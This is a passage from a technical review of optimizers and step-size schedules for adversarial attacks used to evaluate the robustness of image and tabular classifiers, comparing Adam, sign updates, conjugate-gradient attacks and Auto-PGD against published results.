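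The exception for saturating activations may be related to η. Once the gradients of such networks fall well below 10⁻⁸, Adam's steps shrink towards zero, while sign steps keep their full length. A tester can check this by lowering η or multiplying the loss by a large constant.

### The evidence against Adam

Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the two optimizers in the supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They ran eight attacks on six robust networks, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, with 100 iterations each. Robust accuracy was 0.64 to 6.47 percentage points higher with Adam in all 48 comparisons.

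The table shows four of the attacks on two of the networks. The probability margin is the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. The two-stage attack, PMA, changes its loss partway through the run.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 WideResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 WideResNet, sign | ImageNet Swin-B, Adam | ImageNet Swin-B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.26% | 70.65% | 58.50% | 57.26% |
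| Margin | 69.65% | 68.62% | 56.92% | 56.28% |
| Probability margin | 69.52% | 68.47% | 55.98% | 54.93% |
| Two-stage attack | 71.90% | 67.72% | 61.04% | 54.57% |

The two-stage attack was the strongest of these four on both networks with the sign rule, but with Adam it was the weakest on Swin-B and beat only cross-entropy on the WideResNet. Comparing the losses using only this version of Adam would therefore have given a different ranking.

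Xie and colleagues conclude that Adam does not significantly improve the attack. Their results support this for the version of Adam they tested, but the attacks they compared differed in more than the optimizer. In the Adam attacks, the change to each pixel was ε · tanh(w), and Adam adjusted w with an initial learning rate of 0.05 and β₂ = 0.99.

With these settings a pixel changes slowly. Adam changes w by at most about 0.05 per iteration, so an unchanged pixel needs 30 full steps to reach 90% of the budget (w = 1.47) and 53 to reach 99% (w = 2.65). Moving from 99% of the budget on one side to 99% on the other would take 106 steps, more than the whole run. If the learning rate fell during the run, these changes would take even longer. A sign attack with a step of 2 levels and a budget of 8 crosses the entire range in eight steps.

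This slowness could explain why Adam did worst in attacks that switch losses partway through. Across the six networks, the gap between Adam and the sign was 2.3 to 6.5 points for the two-stage attack and 0.9 to 2.1 points for cross-entropy. Pixels that the first loss has pushed close to one limit may have to move toward the opposite limit under the second loss, and they have too few iterations left to get there. Adam's averages would also carry old gradients into the second stage unless the attacker resets them. Carlini and Wagner saw no such harm from their tanh formula, but they ran a hundred times as many iterations.

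### Isolating the optimizer

A clean test of Adam against the sign rule would hold fixed the loss, starting points, number of iterations and method of enforcing the budget, as well as the networks, images and budget itself. Running each optimizer with both projection and the tanh formula would show how much of the gap that Xie and colleagues found comes from the optimizer and how much from the method of enforcing the budget.

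The step size is the only setting that should be tuned separately for each optimizer. A step of 0.05 in w moves a pixel by a different distance than a step of 0.05 in brightness, and even with projection, Adam's steps are usually shorter than the sign rule's for the same α. The searches should be equally thorough and use images that are not in the final comparison.

Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* that Adam becomes the sign rule when β₁ and β₂ both go to zero. A tester can therefore make a more precise comparison by starting from the sign rule and raising one of them at a time, which changes only the optimizer's memory. Raising β₁ alone shows whether averaging the gradients helps, though it doesn't reproduce MI-FGSM, because Adam still divides by the size of the current gradient.

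### AdaGrad-type attacks

AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, divides each gradient value by the root of the average squared gradient so far and shrinks the step over time. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* gives it as an attack:

v(k) = ( g(1)² + … + g(k)² ) / k

x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + (α/√k) · g(k) / √(v(k) + δ) ],

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam's scaling is almost the same in a short attack. With β₂ = 0.999, the first of 100 squared gradients still has 91% of the weight of the last, so v̂ is close to a plain average. The main differences are that Adam adds momentum and leaves out the factor 1/√k.

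The same paper introduces AdaMI, which applies this kind of scaling to MI-FGSM. AdaMI divides the momentum m by the square root of a running average of m², whereas MI-FGSM takes the sign of m. In tests on a single undefended ImageNet network, with ten iterations and a budget of 8/255, white-box success was 99.6% for the basic iterative method, 99.8% for AdaGrad and 100.0% for both MI-FGSM and AdaMI. AdaMI's examples transferred better to a second network, DenseNet-121, fooling it 51.5% of the time, against 47.2% for MI-FGSM.

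Again, the simultaneous attack on three networks measures white-box strength better. AdaGrad's success rate was 2.3 to 3.6 points higher than the basic iterative method's, and AdaMI's was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than MI-FGSM's. All three networks were undefended, so even these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would estimate the accuracy of a robust network.

Long and colleagues combined a similar scaling with a momentum factor that adapts to the size of the gradients. Their attack was slightly weaker than MI-FGSM in the white-box setting, where it succeeded on 99.3%, 99.2%, 96.1% and 96.5% of images on four undefended networks, while MI-FGSM succeeded on 100.0%, 99.8%, 97.9% and 99.3%. It transferred better than MI-FGSM to all three adversarially trained targets, but the results on ordinary targets were mixed. They also show that its loss keeps rising after the basic iterative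 method's loss has levelled off, but a higher loss on an image that the network already misclassifies does not add an adversarial example.

Both papers argue that sign-based attacks can fail to converge and prove that their own methods do. The proofs assume that the surrogate loss is concave in the image, meaning that it curves downwards and has a single peak. Gowal and colleagues point out that cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex for a linear classifier. Convex losses curve upwards and can have separate peaks at different corners of the allowed set. Robust networks tend to behave almost linearly near an image, so the assumption is doubtful for the networks that testers care about.

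### Conjugate-gradient attacks

The clearest white-box gains from changing the update direction come from another method. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). It starts with s(1) = g(1) and then computes

y(k) = g(k−1) − g(k)

β(k) = −⟨g(k), y(k)⟩ / ⟨s(k−1), y(k)⟩

s(k) = g(k) + β(k) · s(k−1)

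x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + α(k) · sign(s(k)) ].

The brackets ⟨a, b⟩ denote the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of two vectors. Like momentum, ACG mixes the new gradient with the previous direction, but it recalculates the previous direction's weight β(k) at every iteration from the last change in the gradient. β(k) can be negative, and ACG sets it to zero when the formula would divide by zero.

This choice of β(k) makes ⟨s(k), y(k)⟩ zero. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 0.4) at one step and (−0.5, −0.1) at the next. The change y is (1.5, 0.5), β is 0.8/1.7 ≈ 0.47, and the new direction s is about (−0.03, 0.09). The sign rule would now lower both pixels, but ACG would lower the first and keep raising the second.

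The conjugate gradient method finds the optimum of a strictly convex quadratic function in no more steps than there are variables, provided it uses the best step length at every iteration. ACG has no such guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental. The guarantee does not carry over because a network's loss is not quadratic, ACG does not search for the best step length, and the product is no longer zero once the sign is taken. In the example, the product of (−1, +1) and (1.5, 0.5) is −1.

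Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with Auto-PGD on 64 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Both attacks used the margin loss, sign updates, 100 iterations per run and the same rule for adapting the step size. They differed only in how they chose the direction of each step. Auto-PGD follows the current gradient and adds a fixed share of its previous move as momentum. With five runs each, ACG found more adversarial examples on 63 of the 64 networks. This is a much better controlled test of the optimizer than the Adam test, and it measures white-box strength on robust networks.

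ACG's gains over Auto-PGD are small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, its success rate differed by between −0.21 and +1.01 percentage points, with a median of +0.41. The saving in computation is more useful, because a single run of ACG matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three-quarters of the 64 networks. On one network, a single run took 6 minutes 57 seconds with ACG and 6 minutes 45 seconds with Auto-PGD.

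Yamamura and colleagues attribute the difference to ACG's wider search. ACG moved further between iterations and switched more often from one wrong class to another. Auto-PGD found most of its adversarial examples early and then almost stopped improving, while ACG was still finding new ones at the end of the run.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested ReACG, a refined version of ACG, on 30 networks, again with 100 iterations. With the margin loss, ReACG was stronger than both Auto-PGD and ACG on 90% of the networks. Robust accuracy under ReACG was roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than under Auto-PGD and 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than under ACG.

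Xie and colleagues also ran ACG, with less favourable results. After 100 steps, it left two CIFAR-10 networks with 68.63% and 68.26% accuracy. Their own sign attack on the margin loss, which uses no conjugate directions, left 68.62% and 68.22%. The two-stage attack, which also uses sign updates but changes the loss, left 67.72% and 67.33%. On these networks, changing the loss strengthened the attack but changing the optimizer did not.

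## Fixed and decaying step sizes

The optimizer determines the direction of each update, and the step size determines its length. Under the sign rule with a fixed step, every pixel moves by the same amount at every iteration unless the projection shortens the move. The attack can run out of iterations before it reaches the best point if the steps are too small, or repeatedly overshoot that point if they are too large.

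### One pixel, five step sizes

In an example with a single pixel and a budget of 8 levels, the pixel's change δ can range from −8 to 8. The surrogate loss has one peak, at δ = 4.6, the network gives a wrong answer when δ is between 4 and 5.2, and the random start is δ = −6.

| Step size in levels | Values of δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.5, −5, …, −1 | still far away after 10 steps |
| 4 | −2, 2, 6, 2, 6, … | jumps over the target indefinitely |
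| 1 | −5, −4, …, 4 | succeeds at step 10 |
| 8, halved after every step | 2, 6, 4 | succeeds at step 3 |
| 8, divided by 10 after every step | 2, 2.8, 2.88, … | stalls below 2.9 |

K steps of size a move a pixel by at most K·a. An attack that starts from the original image therefore needs K·a ≥ ε to reach the limits of the budget. After a random start, the far limit is up to 2ε away. Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 levels, a total of 14 levels, so a pixel that started at one limit could not quite reach the other. Their 20-step test attack could move a pixel by up to 40 levels.

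These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because steps in opposite directions cancel.

With a step of 4, the pixel can only take the values −6, −2, 2 and 6. Once the pixel has passed the peak, it stays within 4 levels of the peak but gets no closer. In a real image, all the pixels change at once, so the best value for each pixel also shifts.

With a decaying step size, the attack can cross the allowed range quickly and then search finely, as long as the steps don't shrink too fast. If the step starts at 8 levels and is halved each time, the steps add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 levels, the full width of the range. If it is divided by ten each time, they add up to only 8.9 levels, and the pixel needed to move at least 10.

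### Ten small steps against one large step

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested attacks on security classifiers, including a small neural network that detects malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15, a set of network records with 43 numeric features. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. Ten-step PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than one-step FGSM, so they repeated PGD with five step sizes.

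For each step size, they ran the attack at ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30 and averaged the network's accuracy across them. A lower average means a stronger attack. The values in the two middle columns of the table are calculated rather than measured, and assume that the attack starts from the original record.

| Attack | Farthest a feature can move | Nonzero budgets it can use in full | Average accuracy |
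|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | the whole budget | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its steps were large enough to reach the limit at every budget, as the K·a rule predicts. With a step of 0.01, the attack falls short at large budgets, since ten steps add up to 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget. At small budgets such as 0.033, the projection puts any feature that overshoots exactly on the limit, where FGSM would also put it. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result the other way round. They write that a step of 0.01 falls short at small budgets because the projection cuts off the overshoot, and that it recovers at 0.30, which they mistakenly equate with ten steps of 0.01.

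They also regard the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to images. For future work they recommend a step equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. With steps that short, as in the tests of MI-FGSM, a single step in the wrong direction prevents the attack from using the full budget. Their own strongest attacks took longer steps. At a budget of 0.30 the recommended step would be 0.03, but the two best settings were 0.05 and 0.10. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between those two settings may be noise.

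### Exact cycles

Larger fixed steps can make a PGD attack cycle through the same points. If PGD uses a fixed step size without momentum and the network is deterministic, each point depends only on the previous one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same sequence forever.

Suppose two pixels each have a budget of 8 levels and the step is fixed at 2. Raising the first pixel always raises the loss, so it stays at its limit of 8. The loss is highest when the second pixel has changed by 0.7. The changes to the two pixels then alternate between (8, 0) and (8, 2), and further iterations get no closer to the maximum.

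An attack with a fixed step can return to exactly the same image because each pixel can take only a few values. If the attack starts from the original image with a step of ε/4, the change to a pixel can take only nine values between −ε and ε, provided the pixel is not close to black or white. The number of possible images is finite, so the attack must eventually repeat one. With 9³⁰⁷² combinations for a CIFAR-10 image, this need not happen soon, but Doldo and colleagues found that it often does. Among images that withstood the attack, the median number of iterations before entering a cycle was 33 on one CIFAR-10 network and 442 on another.

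They found many two-point cycles and some longer ones, all on the boundary of the allowed set. In one two-point cycle, successive sign vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If a fraction f of the signs flips at each iteration, the similarity is 1 − 2f, so about 15% of the pixel values were moving back and forth. The other 85% kept the same sign but didn't move, so they must have been at a limit of their allowed range.

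Their attack tests for cycles after every update:

1. If the network misclassifies the new image, stop and record a success.
2. If the new image matches an earlier one from the same run, stop and record a failure.
3. Otherwise, store the image and continue.

Storing up to a thousand full images per run would take a lot of memory, so the attack stores a short fingerprint of each. To compute it, the attack multiplies the pixel changes by fixed random weights and hashes the sum. Two different images could share a fingerprint and end a run too early, but robust accuracy was identical with and without detection on all 12 networks that Doldo and colleagues tested.

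The tests used a step of ε/4 and at most 1,000 iterations per image. The table shows five of the networks, with iterations totalled over all test images.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Iterations without detection | Iterations with detection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% |
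| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.83 million | 0.18 million | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.53 million | 4.45 million | 1.7% |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 5.97 million | 0.22 million | 96.4% |

Both versions stopped at the first success, so the savings come from cycle detection alone. The savings reached about 90% or more on eight of the 12 networks. On two CIFAR-100 networks, few cycles formed, and the extra checks made the attack up to 2% slower. Savings are smaller for shorter runs. With a limit of 100 iterations, detection cut the work by 20% to 60% in several cases.

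A tester can spend the saved iterations on restarts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They restarted the attack from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared, using a total of 500 iterations per image. Robust accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points on five of the networks and rose by 0.01 and 0.03 points on the other two, where cycles were rare.

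Cycle detection doesn't work with a decaying step, because an attack that returns to an earlier point takes a shorter step from it than before. That shorter step could also break the cycle. In the two-pixel example, it would let the second pixel settle closer to 0.7 and raise the loss. Doldo and colleagues caution that a point with a higher loss may make the network less confident without changing its answer.

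### Step decay and cosine decay

Attackers who vary the step size usually start with large steps and reduce them later, according to Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They also note that the best fixed step size depends greatly on the network. A schedule that uses many step sizes is less likely to miss the useful ones. Some schedules are set in advance, while others adapt during the attack. Auto-PGD, for example, halves the step size when progress stalls.

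Gowal and colleagues usually start from a step decay. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with K iterations, it is

α(k) = 0.1 for k ≤ K/2,

α(k) = 0.01 for K/2 < k ≤ 3K/4,

α(k) = 0.001 for k > 3K/4.

A budget of 8/255 is about 0.0314 on this scale, so the three step sizes are 3.19ε, 0.319ε and 0.0319ε. Because a pixel's range is only 2ε wide, a sign attack would spend the first half of the run jumping between corners of the allowed set. Adam's shorter steps let Gowal and colleagues search between the limits of each pixel's range earlier.

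The schedule sets step sizes in units of pixel brightness rather than as multiples of the budget, so it behaves differently on other datasets. Gowal and colleagues also use it on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where the first step is only a third of the budget and a pixel needs six steps of that size to cross its allowed range. They warn that even settings that usually work need tuning for each case.

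Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, reduce the step smoothly from 2ε towards zero. For a run with a single stage, this cosine decay is

α(k) = ε · (1 + cos(π(k − 1)/K)).

GAMA-PGD, one of the strongest attacks in the comparison by Antoniou and colleagues, also starts with a step of 2ε but divides it by ten at iterations 60 and 85. The table gives the step size in brightness levels for a budget of 8 levels and a run of 100 iterations.

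| Iteration | Fixed step, ε/4 | Step decay | GAMA-PGD | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 51 | 2 | 2.55 | 16 | 8 |
| 76 | 2 | 0.255 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.255 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

All three decaying schedules begin by moving every pixel to a limit of its allowed range. This makes sense if the loss is close to linear in the image, because a linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The cycles that Doldo and colleagues found are all on the boundary, which is consistent with a nearly linear loss.

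Under cosine decay, steps become shorter than 2 levels only in the last 23 of the 100 iterations. Those 23 steps still add up to about 2.1ε, so a pixel at the wrong limit can just cross to the other one. Under step decay, a pixel can move by at most 6.4 levels in the last 25 iterations, which is less than half its range, so a pixel at the wrong limit by then cannot reach the other one.

The large first step also makes the exact starting point less important. After a step of 2ε, a pixel's position depends only on the sign of its gradient at the start. The same applies to the two-stage attack in Xie et al.'s *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, where the cosine schedule restarts at 2ε when the loss changes, at iteration 25 of 100. The first stage therefore affects the second only through the signs of the new loss's gradient at the last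 point.

*PGD-Imp* (2024) uses decay for a different purpose, to fool the network with changes that are as small as possible. It scales a chosen sequence of coefficients η so that the steps add up to the budget:

α(k) = ε · η(k) / (η(1) + … + η(K)).

With a budget of 8 levels and coefficients 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the steps are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 levels. If the first step lowers a pixel's value and the other three raise it, the pixel ends only 1.6 levels above its original value. This suits an attack meant to keep changes small, but a test of robust accuracy at a given budget would leave much of that budget unused.

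The evidence that decay strengthens PGD is mostly indirect. Gowal and colleagues publish no comparison of the same attack with and without decay to support their remark about masked gradients. Ma and colleagues use cosine decay, as do Xie and colleagues, but both attacks also change the loss during the run, so their gains over ordinary PGD could come from either change.

Doldo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a better step-size schedule could gain. Their fixed-step attack with cross-entropy came close to RobustBench's combination of attacks on ImageNet, within 3 percentage points of it on every CIFAR-10 network, and within 7 points on every CIFAR-100 network. Better losses and other kinds of attack may account for some of these gaps, so a better schedule could probably close only part of them.

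### Steps that can only shrink

Tao and colleagues argue that the sign rule needs a separate decaying step for each pixel. They begin by rewriting the sign update for a pixel with gradient g as

x(k) = x(k−1) + (α/|g(k)|) · g(k).

In this form, the pixel follows its raw gradient with a step size of α/|g|. If α is 1.6 levels, the step size is 3.2 for a gradient of 0.5 and 160 for a gradient of 0.01. The step size therefore grows as the gradient shrinks near a peak, whereas classical convergence proofs require it to decay. Rewriting the update doesn't change the attack, since the pixel moves by 1.6 levels in both cases. The sign rule fails to settle because the pixel keeps taking full steps however flat the loss becomes.

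Their remedy borrows a rule from AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose step sizes can't increase. Applied to MI-FGSM, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, it gives

m(k) = β(k) · m(k−1) + g(k)/‖g(k)‖₁

d(k) = min{ 1/|m(k)|, d(k−1) }, with d(0) = 1

x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + α(k) · d(k) · m(k) ].

Each pixel has its own d, which never increases. The product d(k) · m(k) is the current momentum divided by the largest magnitude it has had so far, or by 1 if it has never exceeded 1. If a pixel's momentum is 2, 0.5, 4 and 1 at successive iterations, the pixel moves by 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25 times α. MI-FGSM would move it by the full α each time. The new rule keeps some of the magnitude information that the sign discards, and steps shorten when the momentum shrinks.

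However, these formulas would hardly change an image if taken literally. Dividing by the L1 norm makes the absolute gradient values add up to 1 across the image. After ten iterations, the momentum values add up to at most 10, spread over about 150,000 pixel values for a typical ImageNet input. Almost every d then stays at 1, and almost every pixel moves by a tiny fraction of α. The reported success rates are near 100% on the attacked network, so the experiments presumably used another scaling, such as dividing by the average absolute gradient instead of the sum.

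Tao and colleagues prove that the loss at the average of all the points visited approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations:

J(x*) − J(x̄) ≤ O(1/√T).

J is the loss, x* the best allowed point and x̄ the average point. Like the proofs for the AdaGrad-type attacks, this proof assumes that the loss is concave over the allowed set, and it is open to the same objection. Tao and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the set is small and that an adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image. But a loss can rise across a small region without being concave there.

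The attack in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It keeps α(k) constant instead of shrinking it in proportion to 1/√k, as the theorem requires, and it returns the last point, whereas the theorem concerns the average point. The proof's error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − λ)², where λ controls the decay of the momentum weight β(k) = β · λᵏ⁻¹. The experiments use λ = 0.999, which makes that factor a million, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a run of ten iterations.

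### More iterations, worse transfer

A sharp drop in transfer success over longer runs motivated this method. Tao and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method at a budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting examples on Inception v3. The examples fooled it 37.1% of the time after 2 iterations but only 15.5% after 20. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to overshooting and oscillation around the optimum.

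The figures measure transfer, however, and the attack still succeeded on the surrogate model. In Tao and colleagues' main comparison, with 10 iterations, the basic iterative method fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.7% of images and Inception v3 on 18.5%. Overfitting to the surrogate could produce this pattern without any oscillation. Early steps may exploit weaknesses that the two networks share, while later steps may raise the loss by exploiting details specific to ResNet-50. In their supplement, Tao and colleagues report overfitting in both the basic iterative method and MI-FGSM, and remark that falling transfer success typically indicates it.

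Their step size, the budget divided by the total number of iterations, also makes oscillation a less convincing explanation. A 2-iteration run takes steps of 8 levels, while a 20-iteration run takes steps of 0.8 levels. If overshooting the peak were the main problem, the 2-iteration run should be affected more.

Small steps could also reduce transfer if pixel values oscillate. In a 20-iteration run, a pixel that goes up 12 times and down 8 times ends only 3.2 levels from its original value, out of a possible 16. Longer runs may therefore produce smaller changes overall, which are less likely to fool another network. Running the attack for different lengths with the same step size, and recording the loss on both networks, would help distinguish oscillation from overfitting. With oscillation, the loss on ResNet-50 should stall or fall, whereas with overfitting it would keep rising while the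 loss on Inception v3 fell.

The monotone rule improved transfer. With ten iterations, MI-FGSM's examples fooled Inception v3 36.3% of the time, while those from the version with shrinking steps fooled it 41.3% of the time. Part of the gain may come from longer steps, because Tao and colleagues searched for the new method's α between 2 and 4 times ε/T but kept MI-FGSM at ε/T. In their test of the new method, the success rate rose with α and levelled off above about twice ε/T.

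Both attacks succeeded on every image when run on ResNet-50 itself, so we can't tell from that test whether the rule makes a white-box attack stronger. Tao and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on two undefended models that answer questions about images, where success rates were well below 100%. The new rule reduced accuracy by 0 to 4.6 percentage points more than MI-FGSM did, depending on the model and the form of the question. They report no white-box results for adversarially trained classifiers.

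## Auto-PGD: step sizes that respond to progress

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, so the schedule can differ from image to image. Croce and Hein designed it to correct three faults in fixed-step PGD:

- A fixed step does not guarantee convergence, even on a loss with a single peak, and the result depends heavily on the step size.
- PGD takes the same steps whether it has 25 iterations or 1,000. In their tests the loss soon levelled off unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps gave no better results in the end. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.
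- PGD takes the same steps whether the loss is rising steadily or bouncing up and down.

### The update

Under the L-infinity norm, each iteration of APGD computes an ordinary sign step and then mixes it with the previous move:

z(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + α(k) · sign(g(k)) ]

x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + 0.75 · (z(k) − x(k−1)) + 0.25 · (x(k−1) − x(k−2)) ].

The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain sign step. After that, each move is three quarters of a new sign step plus a quarter of the previous move. Suppose the step size is 4 levels and a pixel has just moved up by 4. If its gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel moves up by 3 + 1 = 4 levels. If the sign flips, it moves by −3 + 1 = −2 levels, half as far.

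APGD's momentum uses each pixel's actual previous move, rather than accumulated gradients as in MI-FGSM. A pixel held at its limit by the projection has a previous move of zero, so it starts back as soon as its gradient changes sign.

Plain PGD with the first step size, 2ε, would jump from corner to corner of the allowed set. APGD also reaches points in between because of the mixing. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that has stayed at +8 moves to −4 when its gradient changes sign, whereas plain PGD would move it to −8.

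### When the step size halves

APGD reviews its progress at checkpoints. The first interval takes up 22% of the run. If d(j) is the share of the run taken up by interval j, the next share is

d(j+1) = max{ 0.06, d(j) − 0.03 }.

The intervals therefore get shorter until they reach the minimum of 6%. APGD rounds each checkpoint up to a whole iteration. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint is at iteration 220, so a longer run spends more iterations on large steps. In Croce and Hein's plots, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher when more iterations were available.

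At a checkpoint, the step size halves if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The table shows the first 70 iterations of an invented run with a budget of 8 levels.

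| Checkpoint | Updates that raised the loss | Number needed | Highest loss so far | Outcome | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 of 22 | 17 | 1.30 | no change | 16 levels |
| 41 | 11 of 19 | 15 | 1.42 | halved under condition 1 | 8 levels |
| 57 | 13 of 16 | 12 | 1.55 | no change | 8 levels |
| 70 | 10 of 13 | 10 | 1.55 | halved under condition 2 | 4 levels |

Between iterations 57 and 70, most updates raised the loss, but the other three lowered it so much that it never exceeded 1.55. The second condition is meant for such cases. For example, an attack could cycle through the same five points, with the loss rising four times and then falling back to its starting value, and it would pass the 75% test indefinitely.

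If the step size halves at every checkpoint, it falls below the common fixed step of ε/4 (2 levels) after iteration 70 and ends at 1/16 of a level. If neither condition ever holds, it stays at 16 levels.

"Best point" here means the point with the highest surrogate loss. The ten-class example of Robey and colleagues showed that this point may be further from being misclassified than one with a lower loss, so returning to it can set the attack back if the loss is badly chosen.

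Croce and Hein describe APGD as parameter-free because the tester sets only the number of iterations. They chose one value for each of the other parameters, including the first step size, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the spacing of the checkpoints, and used it for every network. They acknowledged that other values were possible. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* uses an automatic search for better step-size constants on five robust CIFAR-10 networks, aiming for both low robust accuracy and a high margin loss.

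### The comparison on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks whose designers had claimed L-infinity robustness. The PGD versions combined three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with either no momentum or the same momentum as APGD. They ran each attack five times, with 100 iterations per run. They repeated the comparison for cross-entropy, the margin loss and their DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled.

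| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, best single PGD setting | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The counts compare APGD with the best of six PGD versions on each network. This is a demanding test, because finding the best version requires running all six on every network. The averages compare APGD with the single PGD setting that did best most often. For all three losses, that setting was momentum with a step size of ε/4.

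With cross-entropy, APGD's median advantage over that setting was only 0.25 percentage points, and five networks accounted for about two-thirds of its total gain. The next table shows robust accuracy under cross-entropy for four of the 43 networks. Feature scattering and restricted hidden space are training methods that other researchers had proposed as defences.

| Network | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | Momentum, 2ε | APGD |
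|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 91.03% | 89.40% |
| Restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 13.79% | 4.39% | 13.33% | 5.57% | 4.48% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 66.79% | 57.31% | 66.50% | 61.15% | 62.03% |

A tester using a fixed step of ε/4 would have overestimated robust accuracy by almost nothing on the first network but by about nine points on the third. APGD's main advantage is that it avoids such errors without a search for the right step size.

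### Where a constant large step won

With cross-entropy, some version of PGD beat APGD on 11 networks. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six, where the best version was always plain PGD with a constant step of 2ε.

Croce and Hein attribute these cases to gradient masking. They say PGD with such a large step is an "informed random search", which can work better than careful gradient ascent when the loss surface is misleading. APGD begins in a similar way, but its momentum pulls it away from the corners and its step size shrinks at the checkpoints. Both the momentum and the shrinking steps would weaken the attack on a surface where small steps are useless.

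Neither attack estimated robustness well on these six networks. The best PGD version left them with between 20% and 63% accuracy, while a combination of different attacks left between 0% and 37%. On the feature-scattering network, accuracy was 57.31% under PGD, 62.03% under APGD and 36.64% under the combination. If a constant step of 2ε clearly beats smaller steps, that is therefore a reason to suspect gradient masking and try another loss or a black-box attack, rather than keep the large step and trust its result.

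### Separating the parts of APGD

APGD adds momentum to PGD, starts with a very large step, shrinks the step in response to progress and returns to the best point. The 43-network comparison isolates the effect of momentum because it includes PGD with and without it. At a step of ε/4 with cross-entropy, momentum lowered robust accuracy by 0.18 points on average, with a median of 0.03. Its effect was largest on the MNIST networks, at up to 1.2 points. APGD's other changes together lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.84 points on average. Separating the effects of these other changes would require runs of APGD without the return to the best point, and runs that keep the return but use a preset step-size decay.

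Using an index of how widely an attack's points are spread, Yamamura and colleagues found that APGD moves from broad exploration to local search, as the designers of its step-size schedule intended. This finding doesn't show how much the schedule adds to the attack's strength.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a more direct ablation on tabular data. It adapts APGD to records whose features must stay consistent with each other. In a dataset of web addresses, for instance, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address. The adapted attack, CAPGD, keeps APGD's step-size rule and momentum, adds a repair operation after each update, and runs for ten iterations under the L2 norm.

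They removed one component of the attack at a time and tested each version on 20 networks. On the five networks of one dataset, no version had any success. On the other 15, removing the adaptive step raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 32.1 points, with a median of 10.5. The largest increase, from 10.2% to 42.3%, was on a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive.

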